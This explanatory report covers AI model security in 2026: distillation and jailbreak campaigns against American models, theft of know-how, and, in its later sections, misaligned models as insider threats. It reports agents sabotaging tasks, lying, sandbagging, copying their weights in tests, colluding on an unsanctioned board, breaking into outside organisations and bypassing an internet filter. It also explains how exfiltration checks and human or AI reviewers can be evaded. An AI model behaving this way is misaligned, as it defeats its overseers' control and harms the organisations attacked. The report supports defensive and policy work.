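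## 2026: copying a model without stealing its weights

A developer that met every SL5 requirement for securing its weights could still help a rival catch up by selling the model's answers, which the rival could use as training data. The rival could also hire the developer's engineers, who know how to train the next model. American officials had at first concentrated on the weights, which a company can lock away as a file. By 2026 they had practical reasons to look further. No state had been publicly confirmed to have stolen a frontier developer's weights, while American companies reported millions of queries from Chinese competitors whose models were getting closer to theirs. Trump named malicious distillation as the threat in NSPM-11.

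### Learning from another model's answers

In distillation, one model (the teacher) produces training material for another (the student). The copier collects questions about the skills it wants, sends them to the teacher and stores the answers. It can discard bad answers automatically, for example by testing any code they contain. Then it trains the student on the remaining answers.

The calculation is the same as in ordinary training, with the teacher's answers as the text to predict. For an answer of n tokens, the program tries to reduce

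−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

where p₁ is the student's probability for the teacher's first token, and so on. A token with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the total, while one with a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.1.

Someone who steals a model's weights is better placed to distill it than a customer is. A customer usually sees only the tokens the model chose, while the thief can also see the probability of every alternative token, and nobody can limit how many queries they run.

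The most useful answers for copying a model include the steps that led to them. The solution to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, but the working can run to thousands of tokens. In *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, Cheung (2026) describes this "chain of thought" as what copiers most want, because reasoning is the most expensive capability to build and the one in which American developers lead most clearly. Developers often hide the full working from customers, so copiers look for prompts that expose it.

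Securing the weights file does little to stop someone from copying a model through its answers. Under the SL5 draft's approach of limiting outgoing data, a cap of 800 tokens per second would make a terabyte of weights take about ten years to steal, but it would still let out a billion tokens of answers in about two weeks. A developer can instead refuse to sell access to the model or try to identify the customers who are copying it.

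Distillation copies only the answers the original model gives to the copier's questions. If the model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen, the copier has no answer to train on without a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around the refusal. Someone who has the weights can remove the refusals themselves. But a copy made by distillation does not automatically learn to refuse. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that distillation can strip away a model's guardrails, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

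### The companies' accusations

In January 2025, OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of distilling its models, according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* DeepSeek had just drawn worldwide attention with a model that reportedly cost far less to train than rival American models. In February 2026, OpenAI told the House China committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. Google reported similar attempts against its Gemini models.

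Anthropic gave the most specific figures, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach, so a company checking accounts one at a time might not notice anything unusual.

The White House took up the complaint on April 23. In a memo quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, Kratsios described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaks used to expose proprietary information. The State Department then named the same three companies in a cable, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the government's plan would worry China's AI companies.

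### The joint advisory

On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a formal warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement." They also said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but did not say it had ordered them.

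| Company | Period | American models it drew on | What it wanted to improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | R1 and V3, including legal work, writing and agents |
| Moonshot | Since mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Kimi K2 and K3, including mathematics and software engineering |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude and GPT-5 | Qwen, including customer service and software engineering |
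| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini | M2, including reasoning and software engineering |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT-5 versions | Step 4, for coding and agents |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Chain-of-thought reasoning |

According to the agencies, the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. They also used "transfer stations," gray-market services that forward requests and hide their country of origin. If a provider blocked one route, software switched to another. MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to develop its own software, and planted instructions to make the tool respond as if it were a MiniMax product.

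The agencies list models and skills in detail, but their accounts of the individual companies include no traffic logs or account records that an outsider could check. They say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and R1 came out early that year. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, but GPT-5 still came out after the stated period. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published, so using it required no secret access.

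These errors or ambiguities don't refute the main accusation, which fits what three American developers had reported. But the agencies may have relied on those developers' data, in which case the advisory is not independent confirmation.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. RAND notes that DeepSeek itself said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

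### How to give a copier worse answers

The agencies want developers to look for accounts that run around the clock without human pauses, new subscriptions that immediately reach their limits, and groups of accounts that act together. They also want developers, cloud providers and resellers to share what they find, because someone copying a model can spread requests across companies so that no single company sees the pattern.

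Their more unusual advice is to make a model's outputs less useful for training a copy. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), a provider can shorten the model's reasoning, have it reach correct answers by different paths, or make its style inconsistent. The provider can also switch a suspected copier to a weaker model without saying so.

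Weakening the model for suspected copiers could make distillation less profitable without cutting off all foreign customers, but it could also harm honest customers. A university group that runs automated experiments day and night resembles a copier in several ways, and it might publish results without knowing that the provider had weakened the model. The agencies report that copiers already test answers for signs of such countermeasures, which ordinary customers are less likely to do.

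Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and export restrictions over distillation campaigns that "cross the line into IP theft," according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. His wording does not define that line. Breaking a provider's terms of use is a breach of contract, which is easier to prove than IP theft.

China's embassy in Washington called the accusation a deliberate attack on the country's AI industry. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China's progress reflected its own strength in science and technology. China's commerce ministry in turn accused the United States of having "extensively distilled Chinese models," according to a Reuters report cited by ITPro. CNN asked DeepSeek and Alibaba for comment but reported no reply. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the American campaign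 is a way to unite the industry, Congress and the executive branch behind one agenda. That may be right about the campaign's political use, but it does not settle whether the distillation took place.

### Why know-how is harder to contain

A rival can also learn how to build such a model itself. RAND's study of this problem, published on July 20, 2026, covers "algorithmic insights," the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Some, such as a new architecture or a way to clean data, improve the main training run. Others improve a model after that run or make it run more efficiently.

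RAND cites research showing that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a developer whose methods were a year out of date would need about 2.8 times as many chips for the same result.

A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but can use stolen know-how to improve every model they train afterward. RAND gives the example of training on human preferences, the technique that made chatbots much more useful. Stealing it before it was published would not have given the thief a model to run, but could have improved all their later ones.

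Some of the most valuable insights are short enough to pass on in a brief conversation. Participants in RAND's workshop thought the idea behind the transformer, the architecture of modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Outsiders can also sometimes infer a technique from how a product behaves.

RAND counts 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories it used for weights. Six are new:

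- drawing information out of employees in conversation
- learning from former employees
- surveillance inside the company
- surveillance from outside
- reading someone's screen over their shoulder
- poisoning data in preparation for extracting insights

Human intelligence, physical access, and hard-to-get access to data or networks account for 25 of the 44 vectors for obtaining insights, compared with 15 of the 38 for weights. The experts gave amateurs almost no chance of obtaining weights with a bribe, but rated human intelligence methods as highly feasible for obtaining insights, even for amateurs, who may only have to ask the right question at a conference.

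The five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the same five classes of attacker. ISL1 and ISL2 consist mostly of ordinary good practice and restricting information to people who need it. ISL3 adds formal classification of information, insider threat programs, divided networks and checks on suppliers. At ISL4 and ISL5, staff might have to work in isolated, shielded buildings, pass government-standard vetting, and accept limits on remote work, travel and communication. RAND says some of these measures might require government support and years of preparation.

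The main principle is compartmentalization, or dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. One team might know how the company selects its training data and another how it schedules the training run, so that bribing one engineer yields only part of the method. But then neither team can easily notice when its work would solve the other's problem. RAND expects this conflict between security and productivity to be sharper for insights than for weights.

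A company can choose different security levels for its weights and its insights. RAND gives the example of protecting weights at level 4 and insights at level 2. The company still can't neglect the weights altogether, because they reveal some of the methods used to make them.

The study is based on the judgments of 20 experts, whose yes-or-no ratings RAND converted into five-point scores. It does not identify which insights deserve protection or estimate how much damage a particular theft would do. RAND says it is highly contested whether society gains or loses when general improvements spread.

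### Restricting who may use a model

In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed a temporary export control that limited non-US persons' access to Anthropic's Mythos/Fable system, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). The control restricted the use of the model rather than the location of its weights. Anthropic's partners had reported jailbreaks that undermined the company's own controls.

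Biden's export rule had done almost the opposite, restricting where weights could go but letting foreigners query the models. In June 2026, securing the weights would not have resolved the government's worry, because a successful jailbreak gives an ordinary user some of what a thief would get by removing the refusals from a stolen model.

Such a control gives a developer time to repair its safeguards. It doesn't stop an American from using the same jailbreak, and it depends on the provider knowing who its customers are, which transfer stations exist to hide. It affects allies and honest foreign customers as well as adversaries, which would be a serious drawback in a permanent policy.

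### Does weight security still matter?

Spending heavily to protect a model's weights may seem pointless if rivals can distill the model or rediscover how to make it. The strength of this argument depends partly on how much of the model's capability survives distillation.

RAND cites DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1, which reports a test of this kind of copying that involved no theft. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples prepared with its own models to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen about a twentieth of R1's size. On problems from a 2024 American mathematics contest, R1 scored 79.8 percent and the smaller model scored 72.6 percent. On graduate-level science questions, they scored 71.5 and 62.1 percent. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Qwen model by trial and error, without R1's answers, it scored only 47 percent on the mathematics problems.

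So a much smaller student can keep most of its teacher's performance on tests like these. But DeepSeek owned the teacher and could use its full reasoning. A copier who sees only part of the reasoning, or is given deliberately spoiled answers, would probably do worse. Contest results are also weak evidence of how well a student would handle long tasks that require an agent to recover from its own mistakes.

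Kimi K3 is a more recent case, but it is harder to interpret. The agencies say Moonshot extracted significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that K3 rivals Fable 5 on key benchmarks and sometimes beats it. But Moonshot also did its own research and training, and nobody has published results for a K3 trained without Fable 5's answers. The benchmarks therefore don't show how much distillation contributed to K3's performance.

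These results support the best argument against giving priority to weights. A company that can buy most of a model's useful abilities through subscriptions has little reason to risk espionage. Technology analyst Alvin Graylin told DW that, for 98 percent of customers, a difference of 1 or 2 percent isn't worth paying 10 to 20 times more. If a government mainly fears commercial competition, stolen weights may add little to what a competitor can already copy, and the developer might do better to spend money on detecting copiers or protecting its methods than on securing weights.

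The case for protecting weights is strongest when the developer doesn't sell the model at all. Anthropic at first shared Mythos only with a small group of partners, so a state outside that group had far less opportunity to distill it. The three routes also make different demands on the copier:

| | Stolen weights | Distillation | Stolen know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the copier gets | The complete model | An imitation of the skills it asked about | Methods for many later models |
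| What it must supply | Chips and staff to run the model | Its own model, and chips to train it | Data, engineers and chips for a full training run |
| Earliest moment | When the weights exist | When it can query the model | When someone knows the method |
| Developer's main defense | Few copies and few people with access | Spotting and misleading copiers | Dividing knowledge among staff |

Copying a model is easiest with stolen weights, so even a criminal group that could never train a frontier model could use one. The other two routes take longer, and export controls on chips can have more effect on them.

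If companies come to keep their best models for their own research, as Thiergart and colleagues expect, rivals will be able to distill only the older models on sale. A state that wants the best model will then have to steal it or build its own.

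## Whether defenses against spies also stop a misaligned model

A developer that keeps its best model for its own research lets that model work behind the defenses meant to stop spies. The model may write software, read internal documents and run experiments close to the machines that hold its weights. If it is misaligned, it could try to copy those weights to a computer its developer doesn't control. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) considers copying by a rogue human and by a rogue AI together, and notes that in either case the developer loses control of the model entirely.

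Measures that block or slow the transfer of a terabyte of model weights should work against both a spy and a misaligned model, because either would have to send the file through the same cables. Other measures only work if the thief is human.

### The model as an insider

In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) reduce the US government's concept of insider risk to two elements: an insider has authorized access, and does something that can damage national security, whether on purpose or by accident. Because the concept doesn't require intent, officials could apply it to a model without deciding whether a model can intend anything.

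Models already run on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon also has a service called GenAI.mil, whose more than 1.3 million users can build agents that work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. As evidence that models could do damage, Pistillo and colleagues cite experiments in which models tried to copy their own weights, sabotaged tasks, covertly used tools they were not supposed to use, and lied about it. They add that a model that did these things in a test designed to provoke them may not do them in ordinary use.

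They also overstate the similarity by calling the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Gekker and colleagues point out that an agent can't plug in a USB device, follow an employee through a secure door or read a password in a notebook unless a human helps. But it works at machine speed, can coordinate with copies of itself, and can try thousands of approaches at once without getting tired. Security teams know how to handle a few trusted people with broad access and large numbers of users with very little, but agents can be both numerous and trusted.

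In Nevo's example of 50 employees, a small doubt about each one added up to a large risk. With 50 copies of one model, the risk depends mostly on whether the developer has judged that model correctly. If it has, all 50 are probably safe, but if it hasn't, many of them may fail together.

A developer can examine a model in ways it can't examine an employee, for instance by running the same test ten thousand times. Pistillo and colleagues want the government to test models in the conditions they will work in, much as it vets staff, and then to monitor them continuously. But a model might behave well only during the test. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models can sometimes deliberately underperform when a tester tells them to, though AISI had no evidence of a model doing so unprompted. Human vetting has a similar weakness. Ana Montes, an analyst at the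 US Defense Intelligence Agency, passed secrets to Cuba for 16 years, until 2001.

### Which measures carry over

| Measure or danger | Spy or disloyal employee | Misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Few copies, on monitored machines | Helps | Helps |
| Limit on outbound data | Helps | Helps |
| Approval by two people | Helps | Helps, if both really are people |
| Hardware that isolates the weights | Helps | Helps, unless the model can alter the approved software |
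| Background checks | Help | No direct use |
| Guards and locked doors | Help | No direct use |
| Sabotage, deception or bad advice without any theft | Needs other defenses | Needs other defenses |

Keeping fewer copies of the weights helps against both hackers and a misaligned model. Either could find and steal a forgotten copy on a poorly protected server, and the model may search more thoroughly.

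Restricted interfaces carry over well too. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo describes three kinds for employees who need to work with weights:

- They can run only programs that security staff have already tested.
- They can run any program they like, but the machine returns only a trickle of data, perhaps 100 bits per second.
- They can work freely in an isolated room, but can't take data out of it.

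At 100 bits per second, transferring a terabyte out would take about 2,500 years. Nevo chose that rate because he thinks people can't usefully absorb information any faster. A developer could put the same limit on an agent that writes its own research code, but it would slow the agent down more than a person, because the agent could absorb information much faster.

Approval by two people is easier to undermine. Developers want agents to do more of the work, and human reviewers who have to approve thousands of an agent's requests may stop reading them. Gekker and colleagues warn that using a second agent as the reviewer gives weaker protection, because models trained on similar data tend to miss the same things and be fooled by the same tricks. If each reviewer misses one dangerous request in ten, two reviewers would both miss only one in a hundred if their mistakes were unrelated, but still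 one in ten if their mistakes were identical.

Isolating the weights in hardware should protect them from a model that has taken over the surrounding computer, just as it should from a spy. But the protection still depends on whoever approves the software. A model that writes this software could hide a way to leak the weights, and a tired engineer might sign it without noticing.

Background checks and guards do nothing directly against software, but they help indirectly to some extent because a model that needs someone to carry a drive out of the building has to persuade or deceive a person. Nevo says that colleagues of a compromised employee usually suspect something, so it matters a lot whether they report it.

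### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Suppose a model's weights take up 1 terabyte, and the developer lets no more than 1 gigabyte a day leave the machines that hold them. Copying all the weights out would take at least 1,000 days, or about two years and nine months, whether the thief was a spy or a misaligned model.

But the thief may not need the whole file. Nevo notes that models still work reasonably well when each weight is stored in 4 bits instead of 16, which would cut the time needed to 250 days. He adds that many frontier models consist of several parts, perhaps eight, and that one part might be enough for a narrow purpose. On that assumption, which favors the thief, the theft would take only about 31 days. A developer that sets its limit by the size of the full file may therefore have much less time than it thinks.

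A public service can't use such a low limit. If it sends customers a trillion tokens a day, at about 4 bytes each, its ordinary output is 4 terabytes a day, and the limit has to be at least that high. At that rate, an amount of data equal to the weights leaves every six hours. A thief willing to wait 1,000 days could take the weights using only one byte in every 4,000. A limit on volume alone can't protect this model, so the developer also has to check what the data contains.

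### Checking that the answers are genuine

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), including Keri Warr of Anthropic, propose such a check in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. They consider an attacker who has taken over the server that runs a model and can change the model's answers before they reach customers.

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, but the randomness comes from a starting number called a seed. With the same model, question and seed, a second run should give almost the same answer. The check uses this as follows:

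1. A trusted system records every question, answer and seed, and which version of the model answered.
2. A separate, protected server picks some of the records at random.
3. It runs a trusted copy of the model on them and estimates how likely each token in the recorded answer was.
4. Security staff investigate answers that differ too much from what the model should have produced.

The two runs won't match perfectly, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order. In the experiments, this left the next token undecided at only about 2 percent of positions. The checker has to tolerate those differences, and they limit what an attacker can send without setting off the check. If it would accept |Aₜ| different tokens at position t, an answer of n tokens can carry at most

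log₂|A₁| + log₂|A₂| + … + log₂|Aₙ|

bits of hidden information. A position with one acceptable token carries nothing, and a position with two carries one bit. If 2 percent of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow one, the average is 0.02 bits per token. A completely free choice among 100,000 tokens would carry almost 17.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from a public collection of conversations. For the largest model, they report that an attacker could use less than 0.5 percent of the capacity, which would slow the theft by a factor of at least 200. They estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends out about a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

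The method delays theft less when a service is busier. In the earlier example of 4 terabytes a day, 0.5 percent is 20 gigabytes, so an attacker could extract the weights in 50 days. That is a worst case, and Rinberg and colleagues expect real attackers to extract them much more slowly. But nobody has published a test of the method on a frontier model, and an attacker might find prompts that leave more tokens undecided than ordinary conversations do.

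Checking takes fairly little computation, because a model can process a finished answer faster than it can write one, and a sample is often enough. If 1 percent of messages carry stolen data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. The burden of false alarms is less clear, because the paper gives their rate as below 1 percent in one place and as 0.01 percent in another. For a service that checked all of its trillion tokens a day, the first rate would mean up to 10 billion wrongly flagged tokens a day and the second 100 million.

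The guarantee also rests on strong assumptions:

- The attacker has not taken over the checking server, and nobody can steal the weights from it.
- The records are complete, and nobody can alter them.
- The attacker can't predict which answers the server will check.
- The attacker can't influence the random numbers.
- Nothing leaks by another route, such as a stolen drive or the timing of the server's responses.

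A state that controls one server may well try to take over the others. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running the checker on separate hardware, perhaps almost cut off from the network, which is feasible because the checker doesn't have to answer customers quickly. They present the method as one of several layers of defense. It detects theft, but prevents it only if the developer holds answers back until they pass the check.

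The check compares what left the server with what the model would normally have written, so it should catch a misaligned model that hacks its server and alters the output. But Rinberg and colleagues say it offers no defense if the model reveals its weights as part of its intended behavior. More generally, if the trusted copy is misaligned in the same way, it will produce the same answer, and the answer will pass the check. The developer therefore still has to keep the model from reading the weight file.

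### Models that copy themselves in tests

Whether a model could escape depends partly on its skills, some of which AISI has measured. Frontier models' success rate on AISI's self-replication tests, which cover tasks a model would need to complete to copy itself to other computers, rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025.

The rise is less alarming than it sounds. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that the tests use controlled, simplified environments. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models were good at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access. Even a model with a perfect score might fail to copy itself in the real world or never try, according to AISI. At that time, AISI had no evidence of a model trying spontaneously.

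A model that can earn money and rent chips still can't run a copy of itself on them without its weights. If models keep improving at the other steps, protecting the weights will matter more. AISI's report covers models only up to October 2025, so it doesn't show how much of this still holds for the much stronger models of 2026.

### The agents of summer 2026

Gekker and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which agents on harmless tasks hit an obstacle and, without being told to attack anything, exploited software flaws, disabled defenses or got around tools meant to stop data from leaving. Instructions to be creative and make sure the task got done could be enough to prompt this behavior.

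Something similar happened outside the laboratory in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face. In a brief independent investigation published on August 26, METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. About 700 of them joined the attack, so agents in the same test behaved differently. METR thought the main aim was to learn how the test was scored.

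Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three outside organizations during tests it had misconfigured, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On September 20, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on internet addresses and sent a query to an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

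No public report appears to describe a model copying its own weights in any of these cases. The cases therefore provide little evidence about how well OpenAI and Anthropic protect their weights, but they reveal weaknesses in the systems around the agents. Agents could reach the internet from test environments, and agents that should have been separate could communicate.

OpenAI was also slow to find out. The attack on Hugging Face ran from July 11 to 13, and the victim disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI concluded only on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A fast connection can transfer a terabyte in 13 minutes, so a developer that needs a week to trace its agents' actions has to rely on barriers that work without human monitoring.

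A limit on outbound data would have done little to prevent these incidents, because break-in commands and chatbot queries take up very little space. An agent also does not need to move its weights to do harm elsewhere, as long as it can keep sending instructions from the developer's machines. SL5's isolated network would have blocked such traffic, but few companies could run all their tests on a network like that.

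### Harm from a model that stays where it is

Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco, denied the city administrative control over parts of its network. He could do this because he had legitimate access, and checks on outgoing files would not have stopped him. A misaligned model could do comparable damage from inside a perfectly secure data center, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor or planting a flaw in software its developer relies on.

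Bad advice is even harder to contain, because the model's purpose is to give advice. An analyst who asks whether a foreign missile site is active may need only a one-word answer. The SL5 draft suggests letting only a model's conclusions out of the enclave, which would protect the weights but let false conclusions out as easily as true ones. It could also make deception harder to spot if the people checking the advice can't see the reasoning behind it. The developer would have to put reviewers inside the enclave or use other models there, which may share the first model's blind spots.

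Gekker and colleagues expect agents to become so numerous and fast that people can watch only a small fraction of what they do. They therefore want mathematical proof that certain things can't happen, such as an agent uploading more than a fixed amount of data. Proofs suit limits of this kind because engineers can define them exactly, whereas nobody has a comparably exact definition of honest advice.

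Some work on securing agents helps against both spies and misaligned models. A spy who gains influence over an agent can use its permissions inside the network, and the agent can act without contacting anyone outside for instructions. Gekker and colleagues say that the vast majority of research on this danger would also help if a model began to act as an attacker on its own. For example, tighter permissions limit the damage an agent can do, whether it is acting for a spy or on its own.

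### Who counts as an insider

Officials wrote most American rules on insiders with people in mind. The National Insider Threat Task Force's 2012 definition refers to an insider's use of "her/his authorized access." Most other federal texts also describe the insider as a person or personnel, according to Pistillo and colleagues. They argue that a model that took its own weights from a government system could be committing something like theft of government property. But it might fall outside the programs meant to catch such theft.

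Among the American and British measures on weights, Senator Gillibrand's pending S. 4656 comes closest to addressing theft by the model itself, since it would require contractors to report a model's attempts to take its own weights. The British call for information of January 2026 names agents as a threat but lists the damage they might do separately from model theft. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a company policy rather than a government one, says safeguards must withstand both malicious actors and "model misalignment risks," as quoted in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*.

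Agencies monitor what users do on classified networks, but if an AI agent works under an employee's login, the logs may show only that the employee opened a file. Gekker and colleagues recommend giving each agent its own temporary identity, with only the permissions its current task requires.

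## Whether secure weights give more time for alignment

Preventing the theft of model weights might give developers more time to work out how to make models honest, though it does not itself make them honest. A company that slows down to study its models risks being overtaken, so how long it can slow down depends on how far ahead it is. If a rival can steal its latest model, the company has no lead that would let it slow down. For this reason, Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead over China "functionally illusory."

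The argument has four premises:

1. Developers need time to make powerful models safe, and the leader would use extra time for that.
2. The leader can slow down only while it stays ahead of rivals that don't.
3. A rival that steals the latest weights catches up at once.
4. The leader can make theft hard enough before it needs the time.

Someone who accepts all four will treat security as a condition of slowing down.

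### Where the argument comes from

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of the case in 2024. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he complained that AI companies compared their security with that of "random tech startups" and could barely keep out amateurs. He expected that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would decide military competition and that Chinese intelligence would do everything it could to get it. Elsewhere in *Situational Awareness*, he argued that if the United States had a comfortable lead, it could give up part of that lead for safety work.

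The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, presents the argument as a story. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, starts three to nine months ahead of its competitors. China then steals the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2 model and stays only two or three months behind through 2027. When evidence emerges that a later model is misaligned, a committee has to decide whether to slow down, and the main reason not to is that China is so close behind. The story has a different ending for each decision.

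In a later variant, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, China is more than six months behind when it steals Agent-2, and it prepares to release the model under a Chinese name. The writers invented these numbers, and they thought China was about as likely as not to steal OpenBrain's later models too. The scenarios show how a theft could influence a decision about safety, but they are not evidence of how likely a theft is.

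In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the time for safety work would come from deterrence rather than from one country's secure lead. They think rivals would sabotage a project that seemed likely to give one country dominance, and that fear of sabotage would restrain every state. They still want developers to keep weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

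### Does Amodei's call to slow down depend on it?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive asked the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for this because AI now helps to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. He believes today's models are worth studying and that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

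Amodei's plan has three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The second step depends at least partly on secure weights, though the first does not. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. He lists preventing weight theft, restricting chip sales and stopping smuggling among the measures that could widen that lead over the next three to five years.

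Amodei therefore relies on the lead-time argument, but he thinks the lead could disappear in other ways besides theft. Anthropic's own *2028 AI leadership* says that China is close behind because of evaded export controls and distillation, and that action on both might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Protecting weights would only preserve a lead gained in this way.

The 12 to 24 months match the "year or two" that Amodei wants for safety. If American developers stopped completely for that long, they would use up the whole lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

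### What a theft would cost in months

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Spies who steal a closed model on its release day therefore have it about four months before they could download something similar, or six months if they steal it two months before release. The theft shortens the developer's exclusive access to the model by the same amount.

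Other comparisons give longer gaps. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports Epoch's finding that Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average. Epoch dates models by their public release, so ChinaTalk adds two months for the time American companies keep their best models to themselves. The article also estimates how far behind China would be if it could not copy or follow American work. That estimate starts from a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the leading American companies' roughly sixteenfold advantage in computing power should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months.

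| Who is behind | Estimated lag |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models, by release date | About 4 months |
| Chinese models on average, by release date | About 7 months |
| Chinese models, counting unreleased American ones | About 9 months |
| Chinese models without copying or following | 13 to 14 months |

The four-month figure is least useful for a model that its developer never releases. Rivals can't distill such a model or learn from its public behavior, so they may take much longer than four months to match it. The figure could also grow if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best weights. AI may also soon make each month of research more productive. If it made research three times as fast, a four-month lead would equal a year of work at the old pace.

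A theft might also do less harm than the table suggests, because the leader may be able to pull ahead again. Parrack estimates that one leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, and that this could make its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. If a theft put the two companies level, the American company could do in 4.4 months at full speed what would take its rival 8.4 months, which would put it four months ahead again.

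But the company would have to race to get there. Without a theft, it could work at about 53 percent of full speed and still keep its lead. At half speed for two years, it would gain an extra year for safety work, and its lead would shrink by less than three weeks of its own full-speed research. On these numbers, a well-resourced leader could survive a theft as a business or a military power, but it would lose the chance to go slowly. The calculation is an illustration rather than a forecast, because it assumes that the ratio of 1.9 holds throughout and that the rival doesn't steal again.

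### Security may come too late

Strong security also takes time, and the SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029. Amodei worries that a swarm of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. If he is right about the danger, companies need to slow down while a determined state could still steal their weights.

Parrack uses this to argue for slowing down, because a slowdown would give American companies time to secure themselves. That makes sense, but it means a slowdown can't wait for complete security. The first months would be the riskiest, since the leader would be moving slowly with weights a state could still steal. Less ambitious measures could help in the meantime. For example, a developer that has just trained a dangerous model could keep it on a few isolated machines before securing the rest of the company.

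Lifland (2026), who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead could provide even if nobody stole anything. He therefore expects that the United States will need an international agreement.

Weight security would still matter if the United States and China agreed to limit the training of new models and inspect each other's declared data centers. A state that stole an advanced model could run it on hidden chips without the large training run that inspectors would be looking for. Kumari reports that Amodei wants any agreement either to be strongly verifiable or to be limited enough that cheating brings no decisive military advantage. Both conditions are harder to meet when weights are easy to steal.

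### Would the leader spend its lead on safety?

A company with a secure lead could use it to make money or build more powerful models. American officials have mostly wanted to extend the lead. Trump opposed slowing down, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins," and his former AI adviser David Sacks said every month counted because China was only six to nine months behind, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

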